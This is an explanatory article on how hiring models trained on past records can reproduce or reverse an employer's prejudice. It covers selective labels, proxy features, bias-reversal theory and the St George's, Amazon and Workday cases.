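# How Hiring Models Learn to Reproduce the Past Workforce

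## What a hiring model is trained on

Employers who receive more applications than their recruiters can read often use software to sort them. A hiring model is software that uses statistics to score each applicant, and the employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Developers build the model from records of earlier applicants and employees. Because the records include the employer's past choices as well as facts about the people, the model can favour applicants who resemble the existing staff, even if nobody intended this. Models built from the same records differ in whether they do this, depending mainly on which recorded fact the developers train them to predict.

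The best recent figure on use comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, an unweighted survey of human-resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, their US association. In December 2025, 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. That figure covers every recruiting task, and according to SHRM's *2026 Recruiting Executives*, the most common use of AI in HR is drafting job descriptions, which doesn't involve judging applicants. An older survey, *Shaping the Future of Recruitment* by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, asked 233 mostly midsize and large organisations about scoring in particular in spring 2023. Its percentages imply that about a third had used an AI tool to score or rank applicants at least rarely, and that about one in nine did so often or always. Shares of employers probably understate the share of applicants who encounter such tools, because large employers are more likely to use them. SHRM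 found that 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff used AI in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100.

### The records one application leaves

A hypothetical firm wants ten analysts and receives 1,000 applications. This ratio is realistic, since one early-careers scheme in the UK data-protection regulator's *Key findings* (ICO, 2026) draws around 10,000 applications for 100 roles.

One of the thousand applicants fills in a form and attaches a CV. She first answers a few yes/no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application under a fixed rule, with no learned model involved. A recruiter or a tool then screens the remaining applicants to decide who gets an interview. The employers who spoke to the ICO mostly used automation at this stage, before any human contact, to score and rank CVs, written answers and the results of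 games or personality tests. In *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the regulator concluded from evidence from more than 30 employers that many were probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

Suppose the firm interviews 100 people, including our applicant. It makes twelve offers, and she and nine others accept. A year later eight of the ten are still there, and their managers rate them.

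| Step | Record it leaves | Applicants with the record | Applicants without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Form, résumé, date | 1,000 | 0 |
| Screening | Interview or rejection, sometimes a score | 1,000 | 0 |
| Interview | Interviewers' notes and marks | 100 | 900 |
| Offer | Offer or rejection | 100 | 900 |
| Hire | Post, start date, pay | 10 | 990 |
| Rating after a year | Manager's rating | 8 | 992 |

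The firm wants to know how well somebody does the job, but the closest record it has covers only eight of every thousand applicants, and those eight are far from a random sample. Recruiters and then interviewers selected them, and they chose to join and stay. Some of the 900 applicants the firm rejected at screening might have made excellent analysts, but the firm has no records that could show this. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

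Real records also shrink at each stage of hiring. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their data included hiring outcomes only for applicants who were interviewed. The company hired roughly one in ten of them, and performance ratings existed for only a small subset of those hired. A firm can also have no performance data on an entire group, such as women, if it has never employed any of them or none have ever applied.

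### From records to a score

Supervised learning is the standard method for turning such records into scores. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a way to fill in missing information. The firm cannot yet know how productive each applicant would be, so it looks at what happened with similar people in the past.

Developers arrange the past cases in a table with one row per person. Most columns are features, meaning facts available when the firm makes its decision, such as degree subject or years of experience. One column is the label, the recorded answer the model must predict, such as "interviewed", "hired" or last year's performance rating. A fitting procedure then searches for the rule that predicts the label from the features with the least error.

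In a simple model, the rule is a weighted sum. Suppose the fitted rule starts everybody at −2, adds 0.8 for a statistics degree and 0.1 for each year of experience. An applicant with the degree and five years' experience has a total, z, of −0.7. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any total into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.33. This is her score, an estimate that about a third of past people with her features were labelled "yes". The employer then sets a cut-off: it might interview everyone above 0.3, or the hundred highest scorers. Li and colleagues used a model of this family, with a refinement that pushes the weights of weakly predictive features to zero.

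The training procedure sets the weights based on past cases. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of police recruits. If left-handed and right-handed officers have performed equally well, the data give no basis for putting any weight on handedness, but if officers with degrees have done much better than those without, a degree will probably count. People choose which past cases to include, which features the procedure can use and which column serves as the label. Kleinberg and colleagues think the danger of discrimination lies mostly in those choices. They therefore distinguish two algorithms that people often treat as one, a "trainer" that produces the scoring rule and a "screener" that applies it to new applicants. An investigator who has the trainer's inputs can see what the developers set it to predict and from which data.

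Before using a model, developers normally test it on a hold-out set, past cases that they kept out of training. This helps catch a model that has merely memorised its training data, but not a badly chosen label. The hold-out cases use the same label, so a model can score well while predicting the wrong thing.

### Three things that go by the name of "a good hire"

Employers want good workers, but no spreadsheet has a column for that quality, so the label stands in for it, sometimes poorly. Some police officers make many arrests, and others are good at building trust with a neighbourhood. If the label is arrests, the model will give the top ranks to applicants it expects to make many arrests, and the department will slowly fill with such officers, whatever its chief meant by a good officer. Even in data entry, where output looks easy to count, a firm can choose a poor label. It might record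 hours at the desk instead of the amount of data entered, and hours can differ between men and women because of their duties at home.

Most labels in the table above are decision labels, which record what somebody decided about an applicant, such as to interview, reject or hire. An outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as sales or a promotion. The distinction is not always clear. Li and colleagues trained their model to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, which is mainly the company's decision and partly the applicant's. A manager's rating is an outcome label because only people who got the job receive one, but it is also one person's opinion of another. The choice of label largely determines what a model learns from an employer's history.

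The learned target is what the finished model actually scores people on. It can differ from both the label's plain meaning and the quality the employer had in mind, because the training data contains only certain features of certain people, in a workplace as it was at the time. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that treats women badly, which lowers their output. Its developers choose output as the label, which seems reasonable. The resulting model predicts lower output for women, and this may be accurate for that workplace. But the employer wanted to measure ability, and the model instead measures how people fare under the current managers. The data cannot show how the same women would do under different managers.

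### Pool, selection rate and workforce

People arguing about biased hiring often confuse three measures. Applicant pool composition is each group's share of applicants. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects. Workforce composition is each group's share of the people the employer has hired.

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) gives an example in which 80 white and 40 black people apply for jobs. The employer hires 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the black applicants, so 80% of the new hires are white. The selection rates are 60% for white applicants and 30% for black applicants. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. This process fails because the rate for black applicants is only half the rate for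 white applicants.

Now change the pool. Another employer has 96 white and 24 black applicants and hires exactly half of each group. It too ends up with 48 white and 12 black hires, the same 80% white intake as before, and it passes the four-fifths rule with nothing to spare for critics, since the two rates are equal. Anyone who looked only at the staff of the two firms could not tell them apart. (In practice the staff list is a still worse guide, because it also reflects who left and whom the firm hired decades ago.)

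A model trained on all past applicants, with "hired" as the label, estimates how often applicants with given features were hired. That frequency differs by race at the first employer but not at the second, even if most of the second employer's workers are white.

An employer should also calculate selection rates at each step, because a fair interview round cannot make up for a screening step that has already removed most of one group. If 1,000 people apply, 100 are interviewed and 10 are hired, screening accounts for 900 of the 990 rejected applicants.

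### Why deleting a column leaves the information in place

Deleting the sex or race column before training helps less than one would expect, because other features carry much of the same information. A proxy feature is one that at least partly indicates a person's group membership without naming it. The high school on a résumé is a common example in the United States, where many schools remain heavily segregated by race.

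In a hypothetical example, the first employer hired 60% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants, as before. Equal numbers of applicants came from two schools, one with 90% white pupils and the other with 90% black pupils, and within each race the school made no difference to past decisions. The developers delete the race column but keep the school. The employer hired 57% of past applicants from the mostly white school (nine-tenths of 60 plus one-tenth of 30) and 33% from the mostly black school. A model fitted to these records gives each applicant their school's hiring rate as a score. White applicants then score about 55% on average and black applicants about 35%, so nearly two-thirds of the original 30-point gap remains, even though the model has no race column and gives black and white pupils of the same school identical scores.

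A real résumé has many such features, and together they can identify a group better than any one of them does. First names often indicate sex. So do single-sex colleges, which Mujtaba and Mahapatra say is how Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool could infer it. An investigator cannot establish that a model is unbiased by reading its list of features. When several features overlap, the fitting procedure keeps whichever predict best, and a heavy weight on neighbourhood may reflect neighbourhood, race, schooling or some mixture.

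Many proxies also carry information about the job, so deleting them all is rarely sensible. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend collecting more data in some cases. If the only fact on file is which school somebody attended, an able pupil from a poor school gets the same score as everyone else from that school. Adding her own grades lets the model tell her apart. They also argue that a model sometimes needs data on race to treat people fairly. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for black pupils than the pupils deserve. Only a model with access to race can detect that those pupils go on to earn better college grades than their letters would suggest, and correct for it. The law may not allow that use of race.

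### Language models as screeners

Employers can also screen applicants with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which is trained differently. Its developers first train a base model to predict text in an enormous body of writing. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example answers and preference labels, which are judgments by people or another AI that one of two responses is better. Often they train a separate reward model on these labels to score responses, and use its scores to steer the language model towards the kind of response that was preferred.

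To screen applicants, an employer or its software supplier gives the finished model a job description and a résumé and asks for a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The model need not have been trained on that employer's hiring records. If the scores favour one group, the cause may be the base model's training text, the example answers, the preference labels or the wording of the request. The employer usually has access only to the last of these.

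## Theory: the same records teach different lessons

With some labels, a model trained on a prejudiced employer's records reproduces the prejudice, a danger people often sum up as "bias in, bias out". With others, the more an employer has discriminated against a group, the higher its model scores that group. A small invented example produces both results from the same records.

### One pool of applicants, four targets

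Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to a firm. An interviewer meets all of them and forms an impression of each on a scale from 0 to 100. The impressions are spread evenly over the scale for both men and women, and they predict performance perfectly. An applicant who makes an impression of 73, for example, would perform at 73 if hired. The interviewer never writes the impressions down, so the firm's records contain only each applicant's sex, the hiring decision and, for those hired, their later performance.

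In case A, the firm hires the top 10% of each group, everyone above 90, for a total of 80 men and 20 women. In case B, the firm is prejudiced against women. It still hires men above 90 but requires 95 from women, so it hires 80 men and only 10 women. The firm's developers then build a model, which they could train to predict any of four things.

| What the model predicts | Men, case A | Women, case A | Men, case B | Women, case B |
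|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm hired the applicant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Performance, using hires only | 95 | 95 | 95 | 97.5 |
| Performance, counting everyone else as zero | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.875 |
| Resemblance to staff (group's share of staff) | 80% | 20% | 89% | 11% |

When the model is trained on the decision label, "hired", each group's score is its past selection rate. In case A, men and women get the same score, even though four-fifths of the people hired are men. In case B, women's score is half of men's, so the model reproduces the prejudice.

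In case B, a model trained on the performance of hires instead ranks women above men, because the firm discriminated against women. The hired men's performance is spread evenly from 90 to 100 and averages 95. Only exceptional women got in, so theirs ranges from 95 to 100 and averages 97.5.

In case B, that model learns from only 90 people. Developers who want to use all 1,000 rows can enter a performance of zero for everyone the firm turned down. The women's average performance is then 5% of 97.5, or 4.875. This is about half the men's average of 9.5, so the prejudice returns.

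The last row describes a model that scores applicants by how common their profile is among current staff. In case A, the firm treated both groups identically, but men still lead by 4 to 1 because four times as many men applied. In case B, they lead by 8 to 1 because the firm also selected men at twice the rate of women. This is the only one of the four targets for which a mostly male workforce is enough to lower women's scores.

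An employer could accidentally score applicants by their resemblance to its staff, for instance if it keeps staff files but deletes those of rejected applicants. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes employers mining their data for the features that distinguish employees who had excelled. If developers compare the best performers with the rest of the staff, the 4 to 1 ratio of men to women cancels out, since men dominate both groups. If they only list the traits the best performers share, being male will be near the top.

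### Why a stricter bar can raise a group's scores

The reversal in case B doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a general version, which they set out for police searches before extending it to hiring. An officer decides whether to search a pedestrian. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. The officer sees features that go into the record, X, such as age and location, and others that don't, U, such as how the person is behaving. R is 1 for African Americans and 0 for whites. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer and a search costs c. A prejudiced officer also gets an extra payoff, τ, from searching an African American. The officer therefore searches whenever

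E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left-hand side is the probability of contraband given everything the officer can see. With a higher τ, the officer needs less suspicion to search an African American.

In hiring, prejudice raises the threshold for the group the employer disfavours instead of lowering it. The employer hires whenever E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR, where Y is now performance and R is 1 for that group. In case B, c is 90 and τ is 5.

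Suppose developers train a model to predict Y from X and R, using only people whose outcomes were recorded. Under the theorem, as τ rises, predicted risk for African Americans in policing falls or stays the same, while predicted performance for the disfavoured group in hiring rises or stays the same. Predictions for the other group don't change in either setting. Rambachan and Roth call this pattern bias reversal.

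To prove this, take applicants from one group who have identical recorded features, and let μ be their true average performance. The interviewer's private information raises or lowers each applicant's estimate by an amount that averages zero across them. The employer hires those whose amount is at least c + τ − μ, so a model trained on the hires learns μ plus the average amount among those hired. Raising the bar removes the lowest amounts from that average, so the average rises, or stays the same if nobody was between the old bar and the new one. In the illustration, μ is 50. Women are hired if their amount is at least 45, and those hired average 47.5, so the model gives women a score of 97.5. For men, the minimum is 40 and the average among those hired is 45, so their score is 95.

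Both scores are far too high as forecasts, since the average applicant of either sex would perform at 50. Rambachan and Roth point out that prejudice makes the model overestimate the disfavoured group by more, so its predictions for that group are less accurate but more favourable. The theorem concerns the direction of change and does not guarantee that the disfavoured group will rank above the other group. If women perform worse on average because their managers treat them badly, the model may still rank them below men, though by less than if the firm had hired them on equal terms.

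The same logic applies to an employer that favours a group. If the firm had hired every woman above 80 to increase their numbers, the women on its staff would average 90, and a model trained on performance would score women five points below men.

### When past prejudice carries over

Rambachan and Roth also proved that models trained on the other two labels in their analysis do copy the prejudice. With the decision label, the model predicts the share of a group that clears the bar, which shrinks as the bar rises. When developers fill in zeros for people who don't clear the bar, the model predicts that share multiplied by the average performance of those who do. This prediction also falls as the bar rises, because a zero replaces a positive number for each additional person excluded.

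Prejudice enters the data in different places depending on the label. If the model trains on hires' performance, prejudice affects who is in the training set, but each person's recorded performance is correct. With the decision label or the filled-in zeros, the training set includes every applicant whatever the employer's attitude, and the prejudice is in the label itself. Even a label that looks sensible can fill in zeros. For example, "hired and rated above average a year later" does so when it is coded as yes for the people who meet that description and no for everyone else in the applicant file.

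Rambachan and Roth tested all three labels on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, which cover more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They took stops that had led to a search and hid the officer's stated reason from the model to simulate unrecorded information. They then treated half of the searches as if they had never happened, choosing which half to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of the people searched in the remaining records. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more there. Because the simulated prejudice followed the threshold rule exactly, the exercise shows that the theorems' results hold in real data of limited size, but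 gives no evidence about how officers or recruiters actually decide.

A model that copies prejudice can still be better or worse than the people it replaces. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) analysed this for a model trained on a label that is 1 if a candidate was given a test and passed it, and 0 otherwise. A screener repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate, and prejudice favours the weaker type. But the screener is also inconsistent, because of mood, the weather or other factors unrelated to the candidates, and picks the stronger type a proportion q of the time. If the stronger type passes the test with probability p1 and the weaker with probability p0, the model's scores for them are q × p1 and (1 − q) × p0.

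Suppose the stronger type has a pass rate of 60% and the weaker type 40%. A screener who picks the stronger type 30% of the time generates scores of 0.18 for the stronger type and 0.28 for the weaker. The model always recommends the type with the higher score, so it picks the weaker type every time and does worse than the screener. If the screener picks the stronger type 45% of the time, the scores are 0.27 and 0.22, and the model picks the stronger type every time. The tipping point with these pass rates is 40%. With pass rates of 80% and 20%, it falls to 20%, because a large difference shows up even if the screener rarely picks the stronger type.

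Cowgill concludes that a firm that discards poorly fitting models will tend to discard the ones that would do most to reduce prejudice. Models fit worst where screeners were both prejudiced and erratic, and that is also where switching to a model reduces prejudice most. A model trained on the choices of a consistently prejudiced screener, by contrast, will fit the old data well and pass its hold-out test.

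### What the reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires the interviewer to know something that isn't recorded. Suppose the interviewer in the illustration had recorded the impressions and the developers had used them as a feature. The model would learn that performance equals impression, which is true for women and men in both cases, so no reversal would occur. Nor would it occur if an employer decided on recorded features alone. The employer would hire either everyone with a given set of features or no one, so the people hired would be typical of applicants with those features. Prejudice would then leave gaps in the records. Case B would contain no outcomes for women between 90 and 95, and the model would have to extrapolate.

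The theorem also assumes a specific kind of prejudice, which economists call taste-based discrimination. The employer acts as if hiring from one group carried an extra cost, but otherwise judges that group's members accurately and hires the best of them. Kleinberg and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hiring manager feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if their interviews were below average. In their example, the women hired would average about 25, and a model trained on performance would score women at 25 and men at 95, even though its developers had done nothing unusual. Kleinberg and colleagues also imagine a firm that deliberately hires its least productive minority applicants for a while to give the group a bad track record.

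An interviewer who is merely worse at judging one group can cause similar damage. Rambachan and Roth show that the reversal still occurs when the employer's estimates contain random errors, provided the errors are unrelated to performance and to the private information and meet a technical condition on their distribution. They acknowledge that results may differ if the errors are larger for one group. In the extreme case, where an interviewer's impressions of women are pure guesswork, the women hired are average applicants who perform at 50, and a model trained on outcomes learns that women are much weaker than men. A biased interviewer seems at least as likely to guess about women as to rank them perfectly and then demand five extra points. Hiring records such as those Li and colleagues obtained from a Fortune 500 company could be used to test which description fits better.

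The weakest assumption for an employer is that the outcome measure is unbiased. The usual measure is managers' ratings, and managers can be prejudiced. If they mark every woman down by five points, the women hired in case B have recorded ratings averaging 92.5 and fall behind the men's 95. Any penalty above 2.5 points cancels the reversal. In case A, where the hiring was fair and there is no reversal to offset the penalty, the full penalty is carried into women's scores if the model is given applicants' sex. Barocas and Selbst's testimony gives the example of an employer that rates its disabled workers below equally good colleagues. A model trained on those ratings as ground truth learns that disabled people do worse work.

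Employers often delete the sex or race column, so the result depends on the remaining features. Rambachan and Roth show that if those features identify the group perfectly, the reversal still occurs. Such proxies would then produce a correction in the group's favour, though people usually regard them as the way discrimination enters a model. Imperfect proxies can help or harm the group. Suppose the only recorded feature is membership of a rugby club, which most men and very few women list. If the stricter bar mainly keeps out women who play rugby, it raises the average performance of the rugby players the firm hires, and nearly all the people who benefit are men.

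The theorems assume unlimited data, too. A model that learns about women from ten hires will be less accurate for them than for men. When there are few examples, the makeup of the workforce also affects the model again. Barocas and Selbst describe a job in which a few older employees excel but have different credentials from the many younger employees who also excel. A model fitted to all of them will score applicants mostly on the younger employees' credentials. Even if the performance label is fair to each person, older applicants will get low scores because the model had too few people like them to learn from.

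### What inflated scores cost the employer

Bias reversal may help the disfavoured group, but it costs the employer money. In case B the model predicts that any woman will perform at 97.5, and a firm that believed this would hire every woman who applied. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares how much money two models make for an impartial firm that has only a prejudiced decision-maker's records. One model uses past hires to predict who is qualified, and the other predicts whom the decision-maker would have accepted. Jin considers only applicants from the disadvantaged group, and assumes that hiring all of them would lose money on average.

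Under those conditions, the two models earn the same at exactly one level of prejudice. Below that level the model trained on outcomes is more profitable, and above it the model trained on decisions is. The reason is clearest when prejudice is near its maximum. The old decision-maker hired almost nobody from the group, and the few exceptions were outstanding, so the outcome model gives everyone in the group a score close to 1 and the firm hires them all. The decision model gives them all scores close to 0 and the firm hires none. In Jin's simulations, half the applicants are qualified, a qualified hire earns 5 and an unqualified one costs 6. Hiring everyone therefore loses 0.5 per applicant on average, while hiring no one loses nothing.

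The proof needs some regularity conditions. Jin could not derive one of them from the others, but it held in every simulation. If the result is right, an unprejudiced employer can have a financial reason to prefer the model that copies past prejudice, but only where that prejudice was above the break-even level. The result compares two crude models, and a firm that could estimate how the rejected applicants would have performed would have no reason to use either.

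### Filling in the missing outcomes

Estimating that is hard because of selective labels. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when decision-makers have seen information that is missing from the data, an analyst can in some cases narrow down how fair and accurate a model could be, but cannot get a single answer without further assumptions. One such assumption is that, among people with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to the outcome. The interviewer in the illustration violates this assumption completely.

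The same gap affects attempts to check a model for fairness. An employer can always compare selection rates, because that requires no data on outcomes, but its performance records can't show whether equally good men and women had the same chance of being hired. In case B, the firm hired all 80 men who would have performed above 90 but only 10 of the 20 such women, and it has no performance records for the 10 it rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that measures based on accepted people overlook disparities among the rejected, and proposes predicting the missing outcomes. But if developers extended the pattern among hires to make these predictions, they would estimate each rejected woman's performance in case B at 97.5, when the true average for those women is 47.5.

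*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model scores new people, the organisation accepts those above a cut-off, and only their outcomes are available for the next round of training. If the first model underrates a group, few of its members are accepted, so the organisation gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake slowly or not at all.

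One remedy uses differences between decision-makers. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied bail in New York City, where courts assign judges to cases roughly at random and some judges release far more defendants than others. If a judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show the true rate of misconduct in the whole population. No such judge exists, so they extrapolated from the most lenient ones. A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants who posed the same risk. Their corrected model removed that gap and cut the mean squared error by 12.1%. An employer could copy the method if it assigned applicants to interviewers at random and some interviewers approved far more applicants than others. It would also need enough hires to compare the interviewers,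 more than most firms have.

### Choosing the outcome and defending it

Even with complete outcome data, an employer would still have to decide which outcomes count as good work. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on financial analysts suggesting that men's earnings forecasts may be slightly more accurate on average, while women have better professional reputations. A bank's model would therefore favour men if trained on accuracy and women if trained on reputation. Barocas and Selbst argue that reasonable people will disagree about how to define good work, so employers should consider how each definition affects different groups before building a model.

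US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that hits one group harder without adequate justification. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most important way to cause disparate impact by accident may be using a model to predict a human judgment. They count managers' assessments and customers' ratings as judgments, along with past hiring decisions.

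Kleinberg and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about the courts. A manager who turns down a woman can give any reason afterwards, and may not know the real one. A model's developers have to specify an outcome for it to predict, so a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable. This works only if the firm still has its training data and other records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to keep them.

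Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, expected less from the law as it stood. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, lets an employer defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity. Courts and federal guidelines accept evidence that the practice predicts job performance, and these models are designed to find predictive patterns. The defence fails if the trait the model looks for has too little to do with the job, so an employer that chose its label carelessly could still lose. But a firm whose managers underrate women could test its model against those managers' ratings, find that its low scores for women accurately predict the ratings, and present the result as proof that the model works.

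## Documented cases: a medical school, Amazon and Workday

Commentators on biased hiring software often cite three cases: a London medical school in the 1980s, an experimental tool at Amazon, and a lawsuit against the software company Workday. Only the medical school case has a reliable public account of what the program was supposed to predict.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, developed a program to do the first sift, hoping to save work and make selection more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 *British Medical Journal* article republished by the AI Incident Database, reports that the program's rules came from a careful analysis of how staff made their choices. Franglen then modified the program, and by 1979 its scores had a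 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

As far as this account shows, Franglen set the weights by hand, without the kind of fitting procedure that modern developers use. Later retellings are less clear about this. The Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination*, for example, describes the program as "trained" on a sample of past screenings. Either way, the program's target was the panel's gradings, which are a decision label, and theory predicts that a model with that target will copy the panel's prejudices.

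It did so even though the national application form had no question about race. The program inferred race from each applicant's surname and place of birth, so in this case the developer built the proxy deliberately. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that could act against employers and schools under the Race Relations Act, investigated. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the commission found that a non-European name alone could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and that women lost three points on average.

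Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the program to the commission, had already seen its effect. In a blog post, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans marked the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would have led to an interview and the second to a rejection. This was a small counterfactual audit that changed sex and race together for one applicant. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties the commission reported, which makes Collier's recollection more credible even though it was written 34 years later.

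The *British Medical Journal* reported that the program may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. That is 3% of applicants, or about 4% of those the school rejected at this stage. According to Collier, the school used the program for four years, so the total could be as high as 240.

The journal also concluded that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected bias already in the system. The correlation is weak support for this, because it covers all applicants and the name penalty affected only some. Suppose the panel had in effect docked 10 points for a non-European name and the program docked 15. If a tenth of applicants had such names and the panel's gradings had a standard deviation of 15 points, this difference alone would leave the correlation above 99%. The program could therefore have been much harsher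 or milder than the panel without the correlation revealing it. The program also penalized every applicant with such a name, whereas human selectors probably varied, so some applicants might have had a more lenient one.

St George's discriminated against minority applicants while admitting more minority students than most other London medical schools, so the makeup of its student body did not reveal the problem. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The journal pointed out that such percentages mean little unless the share of minority applicants is known, and nobody had recorded it. The commission recommended adding a question about race to the application form.

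People inside the school had chances to stop the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential. The commission's main criticism of the staff was that many did not know what the program contained and that those who did failed to report it.

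This is the best documented of the three cases. A public body investigated, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). The missing details are mostly technical, such as the full list of weights and the number of past applications Franglen studied. The program selected students, so it is evidence about hiring only by analogy, though an employer's first sift of CVs works in much the same way.

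### Amazon's experimental recruiting tool

Nearly everything known about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people worked on software to crawl the web for promising candidates and rate applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned patterns from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

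By 2015, Amazon realised that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills most applicants had, such as writing code in various languages, and favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which one source said were more common on male engineers' résumés.

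Amazon edited the programs to treat the penalised terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The verbs show why the sources worried, since nobody listing words that reveal an applicant's sex would think of "executed".

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. Later retellings often omit part of the reason, which is that the models frequently recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. According to the sources, the results were close to random. Amazon might have kept the tool if it had favoured men but found excellent engineers.

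Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Reuters' sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the recommendations to find people and then judged them in the usual way. No one has published an estimate of how many women, if any, lost an opportunity because of the tool.

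Dastin never states what label Amazon's model was trained to predict. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* gives the usual explanation, that the model had learned from a decade of hiring data showing that Amazon tended to hire men. That is an inference, because Reuters described submitted résumés and did not mention a record of which applicants Amazon hired or how they performed.

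The missing detail matters because the explanation for the penalty on "women's" depends on the label. If the label was "hired", the penalty suggests that Amazon had hired a smaller share of the applicants who used the word than of otherwise similar applicants. That may be true, but Dastin gives no selection rates, and Amazon did not even disclose the sex ratio of its technical staff.

If the models instead scored people by their resemblance to past candidates, the male majority would be enough to produce a penalty on the word "women's". Suppose developers train a model to distinguish résumés sent to the company from profiles found on the web, and men wrote 80% of the résumés but only half of the profiles. If a tenth of the women and none of the men use the word "women's", it appears in 2% of the résumés and 5% of the profiles. The model will count the word against a candidate, even though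 the data include no recruiters' decisions. A tool meant to search the web for candidates might plausibly have worked this way, and Dastin's explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, fits a model trained on resemblance better than one trained on hiring decisions. This is a guess based on a few sentences in a news story.

The label could also have been a performance rating from managers who underrated women. Or the word could have been a proxy for some job-relevant fact that the models didn't have. With 500 models and 50,000 terms, some of the weights were probably noise, especially if the output really was almost random. Dastin does not report how large the penalty was or how many of the models applied it.

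### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that more than 11,500 organisations use to manage staff and job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. The plaintiffs take this speed as a sign that no human looked at the applications. They also point out that Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could have indicated his race to the software.

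A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem, because the odds of such a run vary enormously with the kind of job. If employers make one offer for every hundred applications, 37% of people who apply for a hundred such jobs will get no offer, even if no one discriminates. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected a hundred times in a row. Neither rate necessarily applies to the jobs Mobley wanted, so the case depends on statistics across many applicants and on how the tools work.

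The complaint contains two theories of how Workday's tools work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes an allegation that Workday's algorithms "are only trained on incumbent employees at a company", which would help an employer build a homogeneous workforce. That sounds like a model trained to favour applicants who resemble current employees, though it could also describe one that compares strong and weak performers among them. Elsewhere, the plaintiffs allege that a feature called Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend such candidates less often, which would mean that it learns from the employer's decisions.

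A model that scores applicants by their resemblance to current staff would do harm wherever the staff is mostly white, while a model trained on past decisions would do so only where recruiters had favoured white applicants. Workday similarly argued in its defence that any effect of the Assessment Connector would vary with the makeup of each employer's workforce.

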